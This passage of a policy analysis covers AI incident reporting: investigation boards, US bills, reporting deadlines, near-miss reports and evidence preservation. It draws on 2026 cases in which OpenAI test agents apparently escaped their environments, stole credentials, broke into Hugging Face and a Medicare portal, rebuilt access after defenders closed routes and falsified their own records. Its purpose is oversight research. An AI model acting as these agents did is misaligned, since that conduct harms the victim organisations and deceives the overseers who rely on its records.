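Speed is a more serious problem. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, but its final reports often take a year or two, and a developer may have replaced the model several times by then. Early findings would therefore matter more than in aviation, and the board would have to tell developers about urgent weaknesses before finishing its investigation. Its evidence could also be less reliable than wreckage, because agents can falsify their own records, as some of OpenAI's did.

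A board would also be difficult to staff. Most people who understand frontier models work, or hope to work, for the companies it would investigate. The NTSB's party system would help, as long as the board had enough experts of its own to notice when a company's explanation was wrong. CAISI could supply some of these experts, but that would again raise the concern about discouraging voluntary cooperation.

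An accident board would also need someone to act on its recommendations, as the FAA does in aviation, but the United States has no equivalent federal regulator for AI. California's lawsuit could force one company to change, but the industry might ignore a board's recommendations. This seems to us the strongest reason to create a regulator alongside the board or before it.

### What the White House accord and federal bills would change

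The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

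Duball calls the accord "self-regulatory", and a voluntary agreement can't give a public body new power to compel evidence. An auditor would also normally depend on its client for access, much as METR did. But if a signatory publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out, the FTC or a state attorney general could argue that it deceived the public, as Bonta argues about OpenAI's earlier promises.

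Three proposals in Congress, none of them law as of 4 December, would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep investigating.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
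|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would change investigations most. Government evaluators would not need the company's invitation, unlike the private assessors that OpenAI has agreed to host. The act's liability rule would make it easier for a company in Hugging Face's position to sue, and so to demand the developer's records. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

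The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would help less with incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI would not have needed approval for a research model it never planned to release. The new regulator might still be able to investigate such a model using its other powers, but only if Congress makes clear that those powers cover unreleased models.

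## How the deadlines compare with the speed of an emergency

The main US and EU rules allow between 24 hours and 15 days for a first report of an AI or cyber incident. The table lists each limit in hours and each rule's status as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the deadline | First report due (hours) | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | The attacked organisation, if it is critical infrastructure | Reasonable belief that a covered incident occurred | 72; 24 after paying a ransom | CISA | No, final rule pending |
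| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Awareness of the incident | 48, 240 or 360, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority or AI Office | Formally, but it covers almost no systems before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Awareness that its model was involved | 48, 120, 240 or 360, depending on the harm | AI Office | Yes, but the limits in hours are voluntary |
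| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Discovery of the incident | 360; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts that establish a reasonable belief | 72; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | From 1 January 2027 |
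| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer | Facts that establish a reasonable belief | 72; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | From 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 is currently the only law in the table with a numerical deadline that binds frontier developers in practice. Its ordinary deadline is 360 hours, and no other deadline in the table is longer.

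### How fast intruders spread and how long they stay hidden

Intruders often spread through a network within an hour. CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026) measures "breakout time", the time criminals take to move from the first system they enter to another. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the criminals began stealing data within four minutes. Even a 24-hour reporting deadline is about 50 times as long as the average breakout time.

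Victims take much longer to notice an intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for spying campaigns and for North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases.

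Mandiant also found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This figure measures the handover between groups, not how fast intruders spread. It is so short because the first group often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. Such handovers featured in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

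These figures come from security firms' own cases and leave out intrusions that nobody found. They also mostly describe human attackers, since Mandiant did not think AI was the direct cause of most breaches in 2025.

The intrusion into Hugging Face was over in less time than CIRCIA allows for a report. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the agents posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face server after eleven and a half hours. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access to several groups of servers, and after 44 hours they were downloading source code. Even a 24-hour deadline starting at the first data theft would have expired about when they gained administrative access.

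The agents do not seem to have been unusually fast. They took about two hours to get from their first command to confirmed control of several servers, compared with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, although the two measurements are not strictly comparable. They were persistent, though. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that they registered devices on the company's private network 181 times and rebuilt their access when defenders closed a route. According to the same article, detection was delayed partly because Hugging Face's monitoring had connected the signs of an attack but the alert was not marked critical, so the on-call team did not get an immediate call. The company said it lost valuable time as a result.

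Even a response within hours can be too slow. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping its tests five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and had taken full control of an underlying server. Only automatic controls or staff already on duty could have prevented that.

An authority is better placed to warn other organisations, but it also has to do so quickly. CrowdStrike's Threat Hunting Report (2026) looked at attacks on software flaws for which someone had published working attack code. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks CrowdStrike observed came within 48 hours of publication. An incident report is confidential, so it would not normally prompt such rapid attacks. But if attackers already have the method, a warning based on a 72-hour report will probably come too late for most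 of their targets.

### The two 2026 incidents under each deadline

OpenAI probably did not have to report either incident under the US state laws, and Australia has no equivalent law. The next table shows the deadlines as if every rule applied to both incidents. Developers' deadlines run from 20 July for the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI linked its agents to it, and from 12 August for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented by then. CIRCIA requires the victim to report, so its deadlines run from 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents, and from 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the flaw.

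| Rule | Hugging Face: report due | What happened | Medicare: report due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, 72 hours | 16 July | Hugging Face told the public that day | 18 September | The agency had told the Signals Directorate three days earlier |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, 72 hours | 23 July | OpenAI had told Hugging Face three days earlier | 15 August | OpenAI emailed 26 days later |
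| Code of Practice, 5 days for a cyberattack | 25 July | OpenAI had told Hugging Face five days earlier | 17 August | OpenAI emailed 24 days later |
| SB 53 and the general limit in Article 73, 15 days | 4 August | OpenAI had told Hugging Face 15 days earlier | 27 August | OpenAI emailed 14 days later |

A shorter deadline would have saved little time in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI told the company within a day and a half of its own alert, so a 24-hour deadline running from that alert would have saved at most 12 hours. The intrusion had begun nine days earlier.

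The Medicare breach is the better argument for a deadline, because OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia. The total delay, T, from the breach to the government's announcement of a taskforce was 97 days. The next table varies one or two stages of this delay at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Change | T (days) | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 0 |
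| 15-day deadline | 83 | 14 |
| 72-hour deadline | 71 | 26 |
| National officials learn of the email within a day | 89 | 8 |
| OpenAI detects the breach twice as fast | 70 | 27 |
| 72-hour deadline, and national officials learn within a day | 63 | 34 |

A 72-hour deadline would have saved almost as much time as halving the detection delay. But this assumes that OpenAI's notice reached the Australian government, which none of these rules requires. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, has no duty to warn a foreign government or even the victim. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict how states can share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act is more helpful because it lets the Commission and member states exchange information with countries they have confidentiality agreements with. Developers should therefore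 be required to tell the victim directly, at the same time as the authority.

The weekend could also have used up some of the time saved. The 72-hour deadline would have expired on Saturday 15 August, and Services Australia let a weekend pass before checking the flaw in the real email.

All the rules limit the notification delay, but only for the party that has to report. CIRCIA can speed up notice from victims but not developers, while the state laws and the Code can speed it up only from developers. The reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois also put some pressure on developers to classify incidents promptly. CIRCIA limits part of the receipt stage by giving CISA 24 hours to share a report with other agencies. Only Article 73 limits the time for a decision, by giving the authority seven days to act.

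None of the rules limits how long detection can take, and starting the deadline earlier would not fix that. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53's limit as 15 days "of the incident", although the law counts from discovery. If the 15 days ran from the incident, the Medicare report would have been due on 4 July, more than five weeks before the date by which OpenAI is known to have documented the breach. Lawmakers could instead require developers to monitor their agents and to record when each incident began and when staff recognised it, so that an authority could see which companies are slow to recognise incidents.

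### What a delay costs when an incident grows

Delay matters more if an incident keeps growing. Suppose an agent controls one computer and the number it controls doubles every *d* hours. After a delay of *T* hours, it controls 2<sup>T/d</sup> computers. The table uses *d* = 24, a figure invented for illustration, and compares doubling with two other patterns. In the linear case, the agent gains one more computer every 24 hours. In the levelling-off case, growth starts at nearly the same rate as doubling but slows as the agent runs out of its 1,000 targets.

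| Delay (hours) | Doubling | Linear growth | Levelling off at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 72 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 360 | 32,768 | 16 | 970 |

Waiting 360 hours instead of 24 makes the incident about 16,000 times larger with doubling, but only eight times larger with linear growth. The choice of *d* matters just as much. If the number of computers the agent controls doubled once a week, it would have between four and five after 360 hours.

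Evidence from real incidents is too thin to settle on a doubling time. OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server process to 41 in under two days. At a steady rate, the number would have doubled about every nine hours, but the published record does not show steady growth. The agents were also repeating one attack on one service, and the number of processes they could reach was limited.

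A shorter deadline also matters more under the doubling model. If an incident doubles every 24 hours, cutting 48 hours from any stage leaves it a quarter of the size. In the hypothetical hospital supplier case, where staff took 25 days to notice, a 36-hour deadline reduced the total delay by less than 5%. Under the doubling model, saving 36 hours would leave the incident just over a third of the size.

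That benefit isn't real, though, because the total delay in that case was 744 hours, long enough for 31 doublings. The agent would then control about two billion computers, so growth must have slowed long before. In the case where growth levels off, the agent controls most of its 1,000 targets within about 11 days. After that, a faster report would hardly limit the spread, although it could still limit what the agent does with the computers it has. Short deadlines therefore help most when an incident is growing fast and someone notices it early.

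For the same reason, *T* should run until the incident is contained, not until it is first reported. A report doesn't stop an incident unless someone acts on it, and Hugging Face had contained its intrusion before it told anyone outside the company.

### The case for slower reports

Critics of short deadlines argue that whoever runs the affected system is responsible for containing the incident. The 2026 incidents partly support this. Hugging Face shut out the agents and OpenAI stopped the tests, and no authority could have done either faster. If the purpose of reporting is to learn from incidents, a careful account written after two weeks is more useful than a confused one written after two hours.

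But an operator can contain only the part of an incident that it knows about and controls. OpenAI could stop its agents, but it could not repair the Medicare server or cancel a password at another company. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted by Mascellino, argued for sharing early, saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection".

Critics also warn that hasty reports will contain mistakes. Both guesses about the attacker's model in Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July were wrong, and the company said it did not yet know whether the attack had affected customers' data. But it had already identified how the attackers got in, and its advice that users replace their access tokens was sound whoever was responsible. Waiting improves a report only if someone uses the time to check it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach was late and still wrong about credentials.

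The risk of distraction is more serious. In the first hours of an intrusion, the people who could fill in a form are often the ones trying to stop the attack. The duplicate reporting duties that Ampyx Cyber describes make this worse, and too many minor reports could overwhelm the recipients. Ordinary use of AI also makes real attacks harder to pick out. CrowdStrike's threat hunters now get 2.5 times as many leads from activity by AI agents as from manual activity.

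These are good reasons to keep the first report short but weaker reasons to delay it, because a few lines take little time to write and the sender can mark which facts are uncertain.

### A short notice first, the full report later

For decades, US nuclear power plants have warned authorities of an emergency before reporting its causes. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are instrument readings and events chosen in advance. When a plant reaches one of these levels, its staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency and another 15 to tell state and local authorities. They must tell the NRC immediately afterwards, and no more than an hour after the declaration. They have up to 60 days to submit a written report on the causes.

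Plant staff do not have to know why a reading is high before they declare an emergency, and they can later downgrade or end it. The NRC answers calls at all hours, and plants rehearse emergencies with the local authorities that would have to act.

The comparison with AI has limits. A nuclear plant has instruments that measure what matters, and officials know how to respond to a warning, such as by telling people to stay indoors. Under SB 53, developers have to judge, with no instrument to measure it, whether a model used deception in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk.

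Lawmakers could choose simpler triggers. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask AI companies how often an internal agent has done any of the following without authorisation:

- expanded or escaped its test environment
- accessed a system
- obtained credentials
- evaded or disabled monitoring
- changed its own permissions

They propose these as questions about the past year, but they could also serve as emergency action levels. Staff can usually check a log for each one without having to decide what the agent intended. OpenAI's agents met at least one of these conditions in May, weeks before they entered Hugging Face.

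Arnold and Llerena's idea of a minimal first notice would suit triggers like these. Covino and colleagues want standard procedures for incidents involving internal models, which would set what reports contain, who receives them and when they are sent. They also propose a common format for alerts about AI agents, and an exchange through which model developers and cloud companies would work together to detect and disrupt hostile agents.

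A first notice could cover six points: who is reporting, when they noticed the incident, which systems are affected, whether the agent got in or only could have, whether it is still active, and whom to call at any hour. "Unknown" should be an acceptable answer to most of them. Asking whether the agent got in might have prevented the misunderstanding over the Medicare email, which presented a completed intrusion as a vulnerability. New York has already accepted that some reports will have gaps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Kathy Hochul said that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated company could describe the limits of its knowledge.

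Someone must also be available to receive the notice. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that covers the United States and Australia, requires each country to have a contact point available at all hours. These contact points exist to help police with investigations and evidence, so they would not suit every AI incident, but governments could set up a similar network for urgent notices from developers. If one had existed, OpenAI could have used it instead of an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

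Neither Arnold and Llerena nor Covino and colleagues estimate what their proposals would cost. As a rough upper comparison, CISA estimated in 2024 that CIRCIA would cost industry and government a total of about $2.6 billion over 11 years for some 210,000 reports, or about $12,000 each. Much of industry's share was for learning the rule and keeping records. A notice with six answers from a handful of frontier developers would cost far less.

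Most of the expense would fall on whoever receives the reports. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, including cover for leave. At $200,000 per person, the desk would cost about $1 million a year, the same as the maximum fine for a first violation under the three state laws. Separate desks in different states and countries would multiply that cost and compete for the same few experts, which is a good argument for sharing one.

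A short notice also carries legal risk for the company that sends it. If a prosecutor could later quote an early mistake, lawyers may want to review every word, which could take longer than writing the notice. CIRCIA's bar on using reports as evidence would be worth copying for the first notice. The full report could have weaker protection, since the company will have had time to check it.

### Reports of near misses

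GovAI recommends reporting near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Events at OpenAI before July are examples of what these reports might contain. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens and used them to create files and run small programs on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence of a link between this activity and the July intrusion. An internal team saw some of the agents' unauthorised internet use at about that time, but it is unclear from OpenAI's report whether this included the activity on Hugging Face.

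If that team had sent a notice within 72 hours, it would have arrived by 29 May, 43 days before the intrusion. Hugging Face could have cancelled the six tokens and watched for similar activity. We doubt this alone would have prevented the attack, because the agents later used other tokens. But a regulator could have asked how the agents were reaching the internet, and that question might have alerted senior leaders to the message board before July.

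OpenAI sent one outside notice before the attack. On 6 July, a day after finding that agents had taken over a shared service, it told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. This let JFrog work on a repair. OpenAI's technical report mentions no outside notice at that time about the agents' behaviour. The later email to Services Australia also focused on the flaw. Existing procedures for reporting software flaws do not prompt a company to mention that its own agent found the flaw and used it without permission.

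Aviation has a well-tested system for reporting near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. It now receives about 100,000 a year and sends alerts when a report reveals a hazard. People who report an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI could take reports directly from employees, such as the team that saw the agents' activity in May, without waiting for the company to classify the event.

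The main drawback is the number of reports. If OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as California alleges, a small team could read a notice about each incident, but not about every attempt to cheat on a test. The number would stay manageable if developers had to send individual notices only when an agent gets outside the environment they gave it. Developers would then have a reason to define that environment broadly, so a regulator would need to check their definitions.

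### Preserving evidence automatically

Evidence can disappear while companies and officials decide whether to report. Kutscher warns that the standard practice of deleting logs after 90 days can leave victims unable to find out how an intruder got in, because some intruders stay hidden for nearly 400 days.

OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach arrived 83 days after the agent entered the portal. Services Australia's log retention period is not public. Under a 90-day policy, the agency would have lost the logs from the day of the breach by 17 September, two days after staff confirmed the flaw and five days before it first asked OpenAI for details. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline, the agency would have had about a month to save those logs.

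If evidence were preserved automatically, no one would have to decide in time to save it. A serious alert about an agent would trigger automatic saving of its transcript, the related logs and the version of the model it was running, and would suspend routine deletion. The copy would have to be stored where the agents cannot alter it. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, a victim has to keep evidence only once it reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. By then, routine deletion may already have removed the earliest records.

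Storage is affordable for a large developer. OpenAI's review of old runs involved about 50 petabytes of data. At typical cloud list prices of recent years, keeping that much would cost about $1 million a month in ordinary storage, or about $50,000 a month in the slowest kind of archive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review. Smaller companies and public agencies would need a narrower rule, perhaps one that saves only the logs connected to an alert. Transcripts can also contain customers' private information, which privacy law may require a company to delete. A preservation law would have to specify which duty comes first and who may read the saved copy.
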